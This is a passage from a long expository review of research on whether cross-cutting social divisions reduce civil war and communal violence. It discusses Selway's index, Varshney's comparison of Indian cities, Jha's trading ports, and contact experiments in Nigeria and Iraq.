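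States that belonged to more than one community based on agreements had about 80% higher odds of conflict than otherwise similar states that did not. Pomeroy and colleagues suggest that governments sometimes sign agreements to manage disputes they already have, and that states with more dealings have more to quarrel about. Either could explain the higher odds without the ties having caused the conflict. Deutsch and Singer's prediction also concerned the system as a whole, and a state could have more quarrels of its own while helping to keep two camps from fighting each other. But Pomeroy and colleagues also raise the possibility that conflict could spread between communities through a state with partners in several of them.

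## Rebel recruitment and the onset of civil war

A government at war can conscript soldiers, but a rebel leader has to persuade people to risk their lives. If the rebellion succeeds, people who stayed at home may benefit as much as those who fought, so everyone has a reason to leave the fighting to others. Selway (2017), in *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict*, reviewed several decades of research and concluded that studies of income inequality had neglected this problem, because they explained why people might be angry but not how anger turned into organised violence. The idea of obstructed recruitment is that the arrangement of a country's groups makes it easier or harder for an organiser to recruit.

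### What makes recruits hard to find

Gubler and Selway (2012), in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, argue that rebel leaders struggle in highly cross-cut societies because potential fighters are less likely to identify with nationalist goals, the group has less control over its members, and members communicate less with one another. Gubler, Selway and Varshney (2016), in *Crosscutting cleavages and ethno-communal violence*, explain in more detail how this happens.

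Suppose that weavers in the two towns are much poorer than shepherds, and that a Catholic leader wants a separate Catholic state. In the town where all Catholics are weavers, they see their group's disadvantage every day, and the leader can easily convince them that they have a common cause. In the town where half the Catholics are shepherds, a speech about Catholic poverty does not describe half of his audience. If he talks about weavers' poverty instead, he also describes many Protestants, who do not want a Catholic state.

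Control and communication depend more on where people live. Gubler and colleagues explain that rebels can find recruits and hide from the government more easily when members of an ethnic group live close together. Neighbours can watch and punish anyone who refuses to join, for instance by shunning them, and news travels quickly. On a mixed street, a Catholic shunned by other Catholics can still talk to and trade with Protestants, and a call to arms is likely to reach Protestants as well.

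Where a group lives also affects what it can plausibly demand. Monica Duffy Toft argued in 2002 that a group considers whether it could win control of a territory and whether its claim is legitimate. A group that already fills the territory has an advantage on both counts. Gubler and colleagues cite Varshney's observation that strong separatist demands in India come only from states where ethnicity, religion and region coincide, such as Nagaland and Mizoram. India's Muslims, by contrast, share a language with Hindus in almost every state.

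This explanation could hold even in countries where people have few personal ties to the other group. A Catholic shepherd may dislike Protestants and still ignore the rebel leader, because a Catholic state would not raise his income. The explanation is harder to check than Gluckman's, because cross-national studies record how group divisions overlap and whether a war began, but not who refused to join.

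Fearon and Laitin (2003) give a reason to expect the obstacles to weaken once fighting starts. They argue that insurgency is feasible where police are weak and the army is inept, and that such armies often retaliate brutally and indiscriminately, which drives noncombatants into the rebel forces. If soldiers punish every Catholic they find, the prosperous shepherd has a reason to join whatever his income. Cross-cutting divisions should therefore matter most before fighting starts, which makes onset a sensible outcome to study.

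### Why the effect depends on diversity

Fearon and Laitin also found that conditions favouring insurgency helped explain which countries had civil wars, while measures of cultural diversity did not. Most studies of this kind measured diversity along one cleavage at a time. In *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset*, Selway (2010) argued that these studies reach faulty conclusions because they ignore how cleavages relate to each other. He added the cross-cuttingness index for ethnicity and religion to a model of civil war onset. Measures of a single cleavage were not statistically significant by themselves, but the index was a significant predictor when he multiplied it by ethnic fractionalisation.

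Multiplying the two lets the effect of one depend on the level of the other. In simplified form, the model is

log-odds of onset = a + bF + cCC + d(F × CC) + other factors

where F is ethnic fractionalisation and the letters a to d are numbers that the computer estimates. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of a war divided by the probability of no war. A rise in CC from 0 to 1 changes the log-odds by c + dF, so there is no single effect of crossing.

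Suppose, for illustration, that c is 0 and d is −3. Going from fully reinforcing to fully crossing lines then cuts the odds of war by 26% in a country where F is 0.1 and by 88% where F is 0.7. The difference makes sense if the danger comes from ethnic conflict, because a country where nearly everyone belongs to the same ethnic group has little ethnic division for religion to moderate.

The interaction also means that the effect of crossing lines could be large in very diverse countries, too small to detect in moderately diverse ones and absent elsewhere. The result therefore does not show that crossing lines prevent civil war in general. A significant interaction term alone is not enough to identify the levels of diversity at which the effect changes.

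The illustrative model has a more serious problem with small minorities. In a country where 95% of people belong to one ethnic group and 5% to another, F is only 0.095, so the model would give crossing hardly any influence. But if the country has 50 million people, the minority numbers 2.5 million, far more than an insurgency needs. Gubler and colleagues observe that the people who start civil wars almost always come from minorities who see themselves as disadvantaged. A leader of that 5% would find recruitment easier if the group also had its own religion and region, but a model that weights crossing by national diversity would give this effect little weight.

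Selway noted a further difficulty with countries such as Malaysia, where ethnicity and religion seem almost inseparable. The index treats them as two separate cleavages that coincide, which produces a low score. If people regard them as one identity, the low score may not reflect two reinforcing loyalties, and it is unclear what a higher score would mean.

### A twelvefold difference

Gubler and Selway extended the test to several cleavages at once, examining how far income, region and religion each cut across ethnicity in 102 countries. They took the dates of wars from a list of state failures, a dataset from research centres in Uppsala and Oslo, and a list of major episodes of political violence. On average, civil war onset was nearly twelve times less likely in societies where all three cleavages cut across ethnicity.

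That twelvefold ratio could apply to large risks or small ones. Desmet and colleagues report in the 2015 working-paper version of their study of culture that a new civil war began in 1.78% of country-years (one country observed for one year). If half of all countries had fully crossing lines, half had fully reinforcing ones, and the average risk matched that rate, the annual risk would be about 3.3% in the reinforcing countries and 0.27% in the others. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one new civil war would be 81% in a reinforcing country and 13% in a crossing one.

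If wars began only a third as often, perhaps because a dataset counted only the deadliest, the same ratio would give 50-year risks of 42% and 4.5%. Either gap would matter greatly to people living in those countries. But even a country with fully reinforcing lines would probably have no new war in any single year, so the index would be a poor guide to when one will start.

The ratio also combines three cleavages. If each contributed equally and separately, each would have to reduce the risk by a factor of only about 2.3. In his later review, Selway reports that the cleavages did not act separately. Income inequality between ethnic groups was associated with more civil war, especially where the groups also lived in their own regions and had different religions. This fits the recruitment argument, since a group's poverty gives a leader a grievance to use, and its concentration in one region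 makes its members easier to reach and keep loyal.

Few countries are likely to be near the same extreme on all three lines. For ethnicity and religion alone, regional averages on Selway's index range from 0.61 to 0.90. If the twelvefold figure compares extremes, it depends heavily on the shape of the curve the model fits between them, and a typical change in a typical country would make much less difference.

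### Income and political power

Crossing between ethnicity and income is also nearly the same as income equality between ethnic groups. Selway treats his ethnicity–income index as the reverse of horizontal inequality, which means inequality between groups rather than individuals. If Catholics and Protestants have the same proportions of rich and poor, the index is 1 and their average incomes are equal. The two measures can differ. If every Catholic has a middling income while half the Protestants are rich and half are poor, the averages can match although the index is 0. Such cases are probably uncommon, so the income part of Gubler and Selway's result belongs with the research on horizontal inequality and is not separate support for Coser. Østby (2008), in *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict*, argued that inequality along identity lines may increase both grievances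 and cohesion among the poorer group, and found more civil war where it was greater. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014), in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, found a similar relationship across countries. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, compared ethnic groups and found that both richer and poorer groups fought more often than those near the national average. Resentment could explain these results even if ties across ethnic lines never restrained anyone.

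Political inequality bears on Dahl's warning about groups kept out of government indefinitely. Researchers have tested its effects with the Ethnic Power Relations dataset, in which experts rate each ethnic group's access to state power. Selway reports that Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min found in 2010 that political inequality was associated with more civil war. In later work, Vally Koubi and Tobias Böhmelt found the effect only in poor countries, and Clionadh Raleigh argued that excluded groups are more likely to rebel when their leaders compete directly with the regime.

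These findings support Dahl's expectation about permanent losers. They do not show that cross-cutting ties would have brought the excluded groups into a coalition, since a government can exclude a group whose members share a religion or trade with everyone else. Hindsight may also have biased the experts' ratings, because a rebellion is an obvious sign that a group was unhappy with its share of power.

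### Ethnic wars and class wars

Cross-cutting divisions might change who fights without making a war less likely. Everyone belongs to both an ethnic group and a class, and Siroky and Hechter (2016), in *Ethnicity, class, and civil war*, ask which will be the basis of a conflict. They expect people to unite by ethnicity where ethnic groups differ greatly in wealth and there is little inequality within each, and they expect class to matter more where the groups are similar in wealth but each contains rich and poor. Their data on more than 100 countries supported both predictions.

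In the first town, poor Catholics might fight rich Protestants. In the second, poor weavers might fight rich shepherds, with Catholics and Protestants on both sides. An observer who counted only religious wars would miss the second conflict and wrongly conclude that cross-cutting ties had kept the peace there.

The index is symmetrical, so if trade cuts across religion, religion cuts across trade to the same extent. By Coser's reasoning, a leader of the poor weavers should therefore face the same obstacle as the Catholic leader, because the people he wants to recruit worship with the people he wants them to fight. Siroky and Hechter instead expect class to become the main source of solidarity. Both could be right if churches in the second town matter less than wages, but then much depends on salience, which the index doesn't measure.

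Latin America has the highest average crossing between ethnicity and religion of any region in Selway's data. Selway's review cites research by Hans Binswanger and colleagues, who linked unrest and civil war in countries including El Salvador to unequal land ownership. A shared religion did not prevent conflict over land, and the recruitment argument does not imply that it should have.

Gubler and Selway's result is evidence against complete substitution, because they studied civil wars of all kinds, not only ethnic ones. If class wars had fully replaced ethnic wars, the total would not have fallen as crossing increased. Research on inequality between individuals is also evidence against it, though less clearly. In 1989, Mark Lichbach surveyed 43 statistical studies and found little agreement about whether such inequality led to conflict. Siroky and Hechter's theory could help explain this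 disagreement, because a single figure for a country's inequality combines differences between ethnic groups with differences within them.

### When values follow ethnic lines

A person's group memberships only roughly predict which causes they will support. Desmet and colleagues used answers to several hundred survey questions about values to find out whether civil war is more likely when a population disagrees about values, has many ethnic groups, or has disagreements that follow ethnic lines.

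They measured disagreement by the probability that two random people answer a random question differently. To measure the overlap between ethnicity and culture, they compared each ethnic group's answers with those of the whole country, much as Selway compares observed and expected membership. On a related measure, only 1.2% of the variation in answers was between ethnic groups in the same country. Even in India, which had the most overlap, ethnicity explained less of the variation than nationality did in the world as a whole.

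The overlap was small, but it predicted war. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between countries, added about 0.44 percentage points to the yearly probability of onset, or 25% of the 1.78% average. (A footnote in the working paper calls this a reduction, but the estimate is positive and the paper's conclusion describes an increase.) The number and size of ethnic groups did not significantly affect onset. Countries with more overall disagreement about values tended to spend slightly less time at war. They also tended to have fewer new wars, but the evidence for this was weaker.

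This is good evidence for the idea that recruits must identify with a cause, because a leader has no common set of beliefs to appeal to where the overlap is low. It is less direct evidence for the effect of cross-cutting ties, since people can hold varied opinions without belonging to any organisation that includes the other side.

The effect is also much smaller than twelvefold. On their measure, Germany scored 0.009 and Malaysia 0.092, a difference of about 3.3 standard deviations. If each standard deviation raises the risk by a quarter, moving from Germany's level to Malaysia's would roughly double it. The two studies measured different things, and Gubler and Selway combined three cleavages, so the figures need not match. Doubling still seems the safer estimate of how much ordinary differences between countries might change the risk.

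Desmet and colleagues used surveys from 1981 to 2008 to explain wars between 1945 and 1999, so they had to consider whether war had changed people's values. A one-standard-deviation increase in the overlap was associated with about a 15% higher risk of a country being at war in a given year. This fell to 10% when they used only questions whose answers had stayed stable between surveys. It remained 15% when they looked only at wars after 1970, and was 13% when they also limited the surveys to people born before 1950.

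They reasoned that a strong effect of war on values would have made these estimates differ more. The checks reduce this concern but don't rule it out. Many wars after 1970 still came before the surveys, and if a war permanently hardened a group's values, the group's answers would look stable in every later survey.

### Shared language and shared religion

Selway's test used religion as the second cleavage. Research on which differences lead to war gives some reason to doubt that a shared religion is an especially strong restraint. In *Language, Religion, and Ethnic Civil War*, Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2017) compared each ethnic group with the politically dominant group in its country between 1946 and 2009. They recorded up to three languages and three religions for each group, which allowed for mixed groups such as the Yoruba of Nigeria, who share a linguistic identity but have several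 religions.

They found conflict more likely between groups that differed in language than between groups that differed in religion. Many earlier studies had suggested the opposite. *Getting Religion Wrong* (Bormann, Cederman and Vogt 2024) cites studies by Basedau and co-authors from 2011 and 2016 as part of the literature that connects religious divisions with armed conflict. It criticizes this literature for rarely comparing religion with any other division. If a country's religious groups also speak different languages, a study that records only religion will attribute to religion any risk that language adds.

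How much more strongly language is associated with conflict than religion depends on how one defines a difference. The 2017 study used four definitions, and language was associated with conflict under all of them. Groups that differed only in language and groups that differed only in religion were both at greater risk of conflict, and the gap between them was not statistically significant. The safest reading is that religious differences are no more dangerous than linguistic ones, which is also what Bormann and colleagues say they set out to show.

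Groups that shared a religion but not a language still fought fairly often, so having one thing in common did not make them safe. But Coser's argument needs a test of whether groups separated by both religion and language are in more danger than groups separated by only one. The study did not test this because it was designed to compare the two kinds of difference with each other.

Toft challenged the finding in 2021 by repeating the study, which had counted conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths, for wars with at least 1,000. The results for language were weaker. But Bormann and colleagues point out that language was still positively associated with war in three of the four models, at a lenient standard of significance, and that religion was not a stronger predictor than language in any of them. They then used another list of wars, with at least 1,000 deaths in the first year, and language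 was the stronger predictor in three models.

Their dispute over Toft's data is more relevant to recruitment. She classified 41 civil wars as centrally religious, but her documentation describes religion's role as ambiguous or disputed in 19 of them. In Kashmir, secular nationalists led the uprising that began in 1989, and Islamists later largely replaced them. In Iraq after 2003, the insurgents at first included former members of the ruling party, nationalists and tribal groups as well as Islamists. A war can therefore change which identity matters to the people fighting it. Anyone who classifies a war by its later character may conclude that it began along a social division that became prominent only after the fighting started.

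### Surveys that follow the wars

The timing problem also affects Selway's index, because it relies on opinion surveys, most of which date from the 1980s or later. One source, a 1990 World Health Organization study of ageing, covered Sri Lanka, where civil war had begun in 1983. A score from such a survey describes a society already at war, so a researcher who uses it to explain the outbreak is treating later conditions as the cause of an earlier event.

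War could easily create the reinforcing divisions that supposedly caused it. Suppose the second town has a northern and a southern district, with 250 Catholics and 250 Protestants in each. Religion and district cross perfectly, so CC is 1. Fighting breaks out, and 200 Catholics flee north while 200 Protestants flee south. Each district now has 450 members of one church and 50 of the other, and CC has fallen to 0.2. A pollster who arrives ten years later would find strongly reinforcing divisions in a town with a history of violence.

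This problem is most likely to affect the crossing of ethnicity with region, since people can move quickly. War may also impoverish the losing side and so change the crossing of ethnicity with income. Religion is harder to change, and Selway found that scores for ethnicity and religion barely changed in most countries with more than one survey. That makes his 2010 result somewhat safer than the result for all three lines together. But if the surveys were all taken after a war, stable scores cannot show what the country was like before it.

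Countries without scores are a separate problem, because they are poorer on average and some have had civil wars. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose researchers have scores for 50 crossing countries and 50 reinforcing ones. Wars have occurred in 24 of the reinforcing countries and 8 of the crossing ones, a ratio of three to one. Another 40 countries have no survey. Of these, 20 have had wars, and the 20 peaceful ones are evenly divided between the two types.

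The true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to one, if all 20 unsurveyed war countries have crossing lines, to about 4.1 to one, if all 20 have reinforcing lines. At the low end, the finding almost disappears. Data from the surveyed countries can't show which end of the range is closer to the truth.

Selway acknowledged that surveys may leave out countries with recent civil wars, but thought the problem was smaller because the conflict data went back far enough. A country that fought in the 1960s may have been peaceful enough to survey by 1995. But including older wars makes the timing problem worse, because they happened long before the surveys. Restricting the analysis to wars that began after a survey would solve the timing problem but leave very few wars to study.

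### A hundred scores and a few dozen wars

The number of observations in these studies can make their results look more precise than they are. Following 102 countries for 50 years produces 5,100 country-years. At the rate in Desmet and colleagues' data, a war would start in about 91 of them, and some countries would account for several. But Selway gives each country a single score for each pair of cleavages, the same in 1950 as in 2000, so a test of whether cross-cutting cleavages matter has closer to 102 independent observations than 5,100.

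A sample of 102 countries is small for estimating the combined effect of three indices. If each index is either high or low, there are eight combinations, with about 13 countries in each if they are evenly spread. If the countries where all three lines cross had only two wars in total, one more would reduce a twelvefold difference to an eightfold one. A statistical model uses all the countries at once, so a single war affects it less than it affects this count, but only because the model assumes that risk changes smoothly with the scores.

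Researchers disagree about how many deaths make a civil war and how to date its beginning. When Desmet and colleagues compared three definitions, the correlations between them ranged from only 0.47 to 0.69. Gubler and Selway used three conflict datasets, and a result that holds across all three is unlikely to depend on one team's list of wars. But all three tests used the same surveys, so any error in the scores would affect all of them.

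Poverty could also confound the results. Civil wars are more common in poor countries, and Desmet and colleagues found that ethnicity and culture also overlap more in these countries. They adjusted for income per head, as most studies of onset do. But Fearon and Laitin treat low income as a sign of weak police and armies, which it can measure only roughly. If weak states also tend to have reinforcing divisions, some of the danger from poor policing may still appear in the results as an effect of group structure.

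National scores can also hide differences between groups. One minority might have its own language, religion and region while several others are thoroughly mixed with the majority. The country's average could then suggest a low risk of civil war, although a rebel leader in the separate minority would face none of the three obstacles. Selway accepts that a measure for each group is better when groups that did not rebel account for a country's score. Cederman and colleagues avoid this problem for income by comparing ethnic groups, but they measure how rich the groups are, not how their memberships cross.

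Recruitment may depend on even smaller areas. In a 2009 study of Liberia's civil war, which Selway describes, Håvard Hegre, Gudrun Østby and Clionadh Raleigh divided the country into squares of 8.5 by 8.5 kilometres. Fighting had reached most ethnic groups and much of the country, so they expected inequality to matter, if at all, through differences between neighbouring places. Selway thinks they would probably have found nothing with a measure based on ethnic groups or large regions. A recruiter who goes from village to village works at roughly the scale of those squares, so a single national score cannot describe the people he meets.

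## Associations, teams and workplaces with members from both sides

The Catholic and Protestant weavers of the second town might never meet, even if the town scored 1 on Selway's index. Each church could run its own weavers' guild, with its own meetings and wool supply. A survey would then show religion and trade crossing perfectly, although no organisation had members from both churches.

A shared guild would add restraints on conflict that don't depend on the weavers liking each other. Its members meet regularly, so people on opposite sides already know how to reach each other when trouble starts. A Catholic who hears that Protestants have burned a chapel can ask a Protestant colleague about it before repeating the story. The guild's officers could lose their members and positions if the town split, and they have money and a meeting hall to use against anyone trying to split it. If the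 members also share customers or credit, a riot would cost all of them income.

### Three pairs of Indian cities

The best-known evidence comes from the political scientist Ashutosh Varshney's work on riots between Hindus and Muslims in India. In *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002), he argued that ties within a religious community and ties between communities have very different effects when tension rises. An earlier article, *Ethnic Conflict and Civil Society* (2001), sets out much of the evidence. Varshney and Steven Wilkinson used newspaper reports to count riots and deaths from 1950 to 1995. Less than 4% of the 7,173 deaths were in villages, where most Indians lived, and nearly half were in eight cities with about 5% of the country's population.

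Because the violence was so concentrated, Varshney looked for local causes. He matched three riot-prone cities with three peaceful ones that had similar proportions of Muslims: Aligarh with Calicut, Hyderabad with Lucknow, and Ahmedabad with Surat.

Aligarh and Calicut were both 36–38% Muslim. Between 1989 and 1992, a Hindu nationalist campaign to destroy a mosque in Ayodhya led to riots in much of India, and both cities had rumours and small clashes. In Calicut, people heard that someone had thrown pigs into mosques and that Muslims had attacked a famous Hindu temple. Peace committees with members from both religions worked with the press and the local authorities to discredit these stories, and there was no riot. In Aligarh, two of the largest Hindi newspapers reported that Muslim staff at the university hospital were murdering Hindu patients. The reports were false, but many people believed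 them, and nearly 70 people died in the violence that followed.

Aligarh had neighbourhood committees too, but their members often came from only one religious group. They took turns keeping watch at night, collected weapons and heard rumours that nobody present could disprove. Varshney thought this hardened their attitudes.

### Associations and everyday contact

Varshney distinguished formal associations, such as unions, business groups and clubs, from everyday contact between families. Calicut had more of both. His survey found these differences in everyday contact between Hindus and Muslims:

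| | Calicut | Aligarh |
|---|---|---|
| Often eat together | 83% | 54% |
| Children play together | 90% | 42% |
| Visit each other | 84% | 60% |

The figures come from only 100 to 140 households per city, in neighbourhoods Varshney chose partly for their history of violence or peace. Even so, more than half of the Aligarh respondents ate with people of the other religion, which suggests everyday contact alone was not enough to prevent riots.

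The contrast in formal associations was greater. In Calicut, 11 of the 26 registered trade associations had senior officers from both religions. A rice wholesaler told Varshney that Muslim businessmen sometimes owed him $30,000 or more without a promissory note that a court would accept. The city had nearly 10,000 porters, about 60% Hindu and 40% Muslim, and most belonged to two union federations that had both Hindu and Muslim members. Aligarh's porters had no union. Its traders' association gained Muslim members in the 1970s but broke up in the 1980s after an argument about whether to support a political party.

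Aligarh's lock industry resembled the town with two guilds. Hindus and Muslims both owned firms and worked in them, so religion and occupation crossed to some extent. But the two groups hardly depended on each other. Some Muslim manufacturers had traditionally borrowed from Hindu moneylenders, though Muslims had since formed their own credit societies.

Varshney used simple arithmetic to explain why a city needs associations. Linking every pair of people in a population of N takes

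K = N(N − 1)/2

links. In a village of 100 people that is 4,950, and most villagers may well know one another. In Calicut, with about 700,000 people, it is roughly 245 billion. An association reduces the problem because a few officers can speak for thousands of members, and officers of different associations can all know each other. This may also help explain why villages had so few riots even though they had almost no formal associations.

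Associations may also be harder to break up than friendships between neighbours. Older residents of Aligarh recalled that neighbourhoods were more mixed in the 1930s and 1940s. Politicians then used gangs to spread violence, and families moved to areas where their own religion predominated. A union or trade association gives people a reason to keep dealing with each other after they are no longer neighbours. Such groups can also make violence risky for politicians. The local leader of the Hindu nationalist BJP in Calicut told Varshney that hostility between the religions would win his party votes, but that voters might punish the party if they blamed it for ending the peace.

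### Whether peace produces the associations

The main objection to Varshney's argument is that mixed associations may be a result of peace rather than its cause. His own account of Aligarh gives this some support, since violence there drove Hindus and Muslims out of shared neighbourhoods.

Varshney's reply relies on Surat, which had gone nearly 70 years without a Hindu-Muslim riot. After Hindu militants demolished the Ayodhya mosque in December 1992, 192 people died in Surat, all of them in the shantytowns. The old city had some arson and looting but no deaths. Its business associations had both Hindu and Muslim members, who quickly set up neighbourhood watches, checked rumours and kept in touch with the authorities. The recent migrants in the shantytowns worked very long hours and had few organisations of any kind.

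The old city's associations existed before the riot, which answers the question of timing fairly well. But this does not show that they caused the difference in violence, because the shantytowns were also poorer and full of newcomers, and either of those could have made violence more likely there.

Varshney also traced the associations back to the 1920s, when Mahatma Gandhi's independence movement created organisations across India. Because they began in a national campaign, they are less likely to have been just a product of local peace. However, Varshney found that the movement was more successful at bringing Hindus and Muslims together where the main division in local politics was already something other than religion, such as caste. The cities with mixed associations may therefore have been less divided by religion to begin with. The associations could still have restrained later politicians,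 but six cities are too few to separate their effect from that of the earlier politics.

John Darby found some similar evidence in Northern Ireland, where he studied three religiously mixed communities in Greater Belfast, two of which had suffered a lot of violence since the late 1960s. Churches, schools and parties were segregated in all three, but the peaceful one had mixed sports clubs, Rotary and Lions clubs and a club for single parents. The United States is harder to explain, because Southern cities escaped the riots of the 1960s although black and white Americans had few associations in common. Varshney suggested that elders or churches may keep the peace in such places by restraining members of their own group. He also limited his argument to riots, since a government that uses its army against a minority can overwhelm any local association.

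### When each side supplies what the other lacks

Two of Varshney's three peaceful cities, Calicut and Surat, were once major ports on the Indian Ocean. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, argued that their peace was connected to this history. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims had an advantage in overseas trade because the pilgrimage to Mecca brought merchants from many countries together in an enormous textile market that non-Muslims could not enter. Hindus in the ports had goods to sell, and Muslims could get those goods to foreign buyers.

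In Jha's account, a Hindu merchant who attacks a Muslim selling the same goods can seize his property and may also drive away a competitor. If the Muslim provides a service that the Hindu needs and cannot provide himself, the attacker loses that service in future. So dependence can restrain violence, but only if neither side can seize or copy what the other provides. Nobody could take over a network of contacts in Mecca the way they could a workshop, a plot of land or even a craft.

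The gains also have to be shared. A few traders with no competitors can charge high prices, and their wealth may tempt others to rob them. Jha connects this with attacks on Chinese merchants in Indonesia and South Asian merchants in East Africa. In the Indian ports, any Muslim could follow the pilgrimage routes and start trading, so competition among them kept prices down and Hindus received more of the gains.

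Mutual need restrains conflict in a different way from Coser's cross-cutting ties. Jha's ports look more like the first town, because religion went with occupation. Selway's index would give such a place a low score, even though its two religious groups need each other. The first town would still not meet Jha's conditions, since a Catholic could steal a flock or learn to keep one.

To test the argument, Jha identified 59 towns that had been medieval trading ports and compared them with other South Asian towns. Between 1850 and 1950, about 10% of the old ports had at least one Hindu-Muslim riot, against 42% of the other towns. After adjusting for geography, Jha estimated that the ports had about a fifth as many riots. The estimate is not very precise, and in the full sample of 248 towns it ranged from about a third to a fourteenth as many, depending on what else Jha adjusted for. Between 1950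 and 1995, the old ports had fewer than half as many riots as similar towns.

The ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, so neither wealth nor the absence of a minority explains the result. Traders might have chosen places where people were already tolerant. To address this, Jha used the shape of the medieval coastline, which had inlets that sheltered ships but should not by themselves have made people tolerant. Estimates based on these natural harbours also suggested less violence in the ports, but most were too imprecise to confirm that a port was less likely to have any riot.

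Other comparisons are more persuasive. Thirteen of the ports had silted up by 1901 and could no longer receive ocean-going ships, yet they had a similar reduction in riots. As a group, towns that were overseas ports in 1907 had no such advantage. Towns on medieval inland routes, where Hindus could run their own trading networks, tended to have more riots. So did towns with a history of skilled crafts, unless they were also medieval ports. Jha attributes this to competition between Hindu and Muslim craftsmen. If that is right, sharing an occupation can make people rivals, and a trade with members from both groups but no shared organisation may lead to more conflict than a division of labour between them.

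Muslim dominance of the ocean trade had ended by about 1700, so it cannot have directly restrained rioters in 1900. Jha points instead to lasting customs and organisations that kept the two religions in different lines of work or spread the benefits of trade. The Bohras, a Muslim trading community with a long history in Surat, have a religious leader who can influence what work they do. One Bohra told an anthropologist that the leader had refused to let his brother in Mombasa switch from selling hardware to selling food. Bohras also pay for clinics that serve people of other religions.

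These examples make Jha's explanation plausible, but the riot figures alone cannot show which custom or organisation mattered. The examples also change how to read Varshney's comparison, because the three violent cities in his pairs had been centres of Muslim political power, where Hindus and Muslims competed for the favour of rulers. Mixed associations in Calicut and Surat may be only one of several ways in which the old trade still keeps the peace.

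### Whether goodwill extends beyond the group

Researchers can assign people to associations at random in an experiment, but not when comparing cities. For *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, Scacco and Warren (2018) ran an experiment in Kaduna, a Nigerian city where Christians and Muslims had fought deadly riots in 2000, 2002 and 2011. Religion there largely coincides with language and neighbourhood. Scacco and Warren sampled 849 men aged 18 to 25 from poor areas with a history of violence and invited 549 of them, chosen at random, to a free computer course. The other 300 took part only in the surveys.

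About a third of the invited men joined single-religion classes, and the rest joined mixed ones. Each student shared a laptop with the same partner for 16 weeks. The course had no lessons about peace, and neither students nor teachers knew the main purpose of the study.

Four to six weeks after the course, the men answered questions about the other religion and played two games for money. In one, they divided 100 naira (about 50 US cents) with another participant. In the other, they could destroy someone else's 50-naira notes and earn 10 naira for each. Scacco and Warren designed this second game to resemble the small gains and larger damage of a riot. The men knew the other person's first name, which in Kaduna reveals his religion, and sometimes knew whether he was a classmate, but nothing else about him.

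The course did not reduce prejudice, even among men with a partner of the other religion. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of the size typically found in earlier research on contact. Men from mixed classes discriminated less in the games than men from single-religion classes, but mostly because the single-religion classes had made discrimination worse. Men from mixed classes did not discriminate much less than men who had taken no course.

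For the weavers, this would mean that one mixed guild is better than two separate ones, but perhaps little better than no guild. A mixed organisation may help partly by taking up time that people would otherwise spend only with their own side. Aligarh's single-religion committees, which kept night watches and left rumours unchecked, are a more dangerous example of separate organisation.

In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) tested whether better behaviour inside a group carries over to strangers. She recruited 42 amateur football teams of Christians displaced by the Islamic State. For a two-month league, she randomly assigned each team to receive either three displaced Muslim players or three more Christ
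ians.

Within the league, Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely than those without to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to sign up for a mixed team the following season. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims. Some were simply still playing with the same teammates, but 15% of the mixed teams had also recruited Muslims from elsewhere.

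Mousa found no detectable change away from the pitch. Players with Muslim teammates were not clearly more likely to attend a mixed social evening or to use an $8 voucher at a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul. They were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours, though they did agree more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions were arbitrary. The restaurant was a 40-minute drive away in a city that many Christians had reason to fear, so using the voucher demanded far more of players than voting for a prize. Each outcome was measured for between 183 and 459 players, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

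Older research on contact was more optimistic. According to the notes to the podcast episode *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, a 2006 meta-analysis of 515 studies became the field's standard reference for sizeable benefits. But a 2021 review of 418 experiments on reducing prejudice found signs that journals had published successes more readily than failures.

The two field experiments are less damaging to Varshney's argument than they may seem. His peace committees needed a few people on each side who could telephone one another and be believed, not Hindus who felt warmly towards Muslims in general. In Kaduna, 88% of the students had saved their partner's number and 92% had been in touch since the course ended. Answers from mixed and single-religion classes were almost identical. Neither experiment tested whether people would use such contacts to stop a rumour. Most contact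 studies also measure only participants, as Grady, Wolfe and colleagues (2023) observed in *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict*, so they would miss any benefit to the rest of a town.

### Faultlines in work teams

Workplaces offer many more cases than cities do, although their conflicts are much milder. In 1998 the management scholars Dora Lau and J. Keith Murnighan introduced the idea of a faultline, which could split a team into subgroups because several of its members' characteristics divide them along the same line. A committee of two Catholic weavers and two Protestant shepherds would have a strong faultline, while a committee with one person of each combination of religion and trade would have a much weaker one. The two towns differ in the same way on a larger scale.

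*Demographic Faultlines*, a meta-analysis by Thatcher and Patel (2011), was for several years the standard summary of this research. It linked stronger faultlines to worse team performance and lower satisfaction, but the journal later retracted it, so its estimates should not count as evidence.

A newer meta-analysis, which shares two authors with the earlier one, reaches a different conclusion. *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) combined 168 studies of 24,953 teams. It separated dormant faultlines, which exist only in a team's composition, from activated ones, where members see the team as split. Teams with stronger dormant faultlines had more conflict, as Coser would expect. They did not perform worse or report less satisfaction as a direct result, and the harm depended on whether the faultline became active.

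The difference between activated and dormant faultlines is close to the difference between salience and what Selway's index measures. The committee of Catholic weavers and Protestant shepherds might work well for years if its members thought of themselves only as a committee, but a proposal to tax wool could make them notice they were two pairs. Activation is hard to separate from the conflict it is supposed to cause, because people who are already quarrelling are more likely to say their team has split.

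## How crossing lines can intensify conflict

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether crossing lines restrain a conflict or have no effect on it. They could also make a conflict worse, and the best-developed argument for this is about money. A long fight needs people willing to fight and people able to pay for it. In a town where every Catholic is a poor weaver, the Catholics have plenty of possible fighters but almost no money. If half the Catholics are rich shepherds, the group also has people who can fund the fighting.

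### Rich financiers and poor fighters

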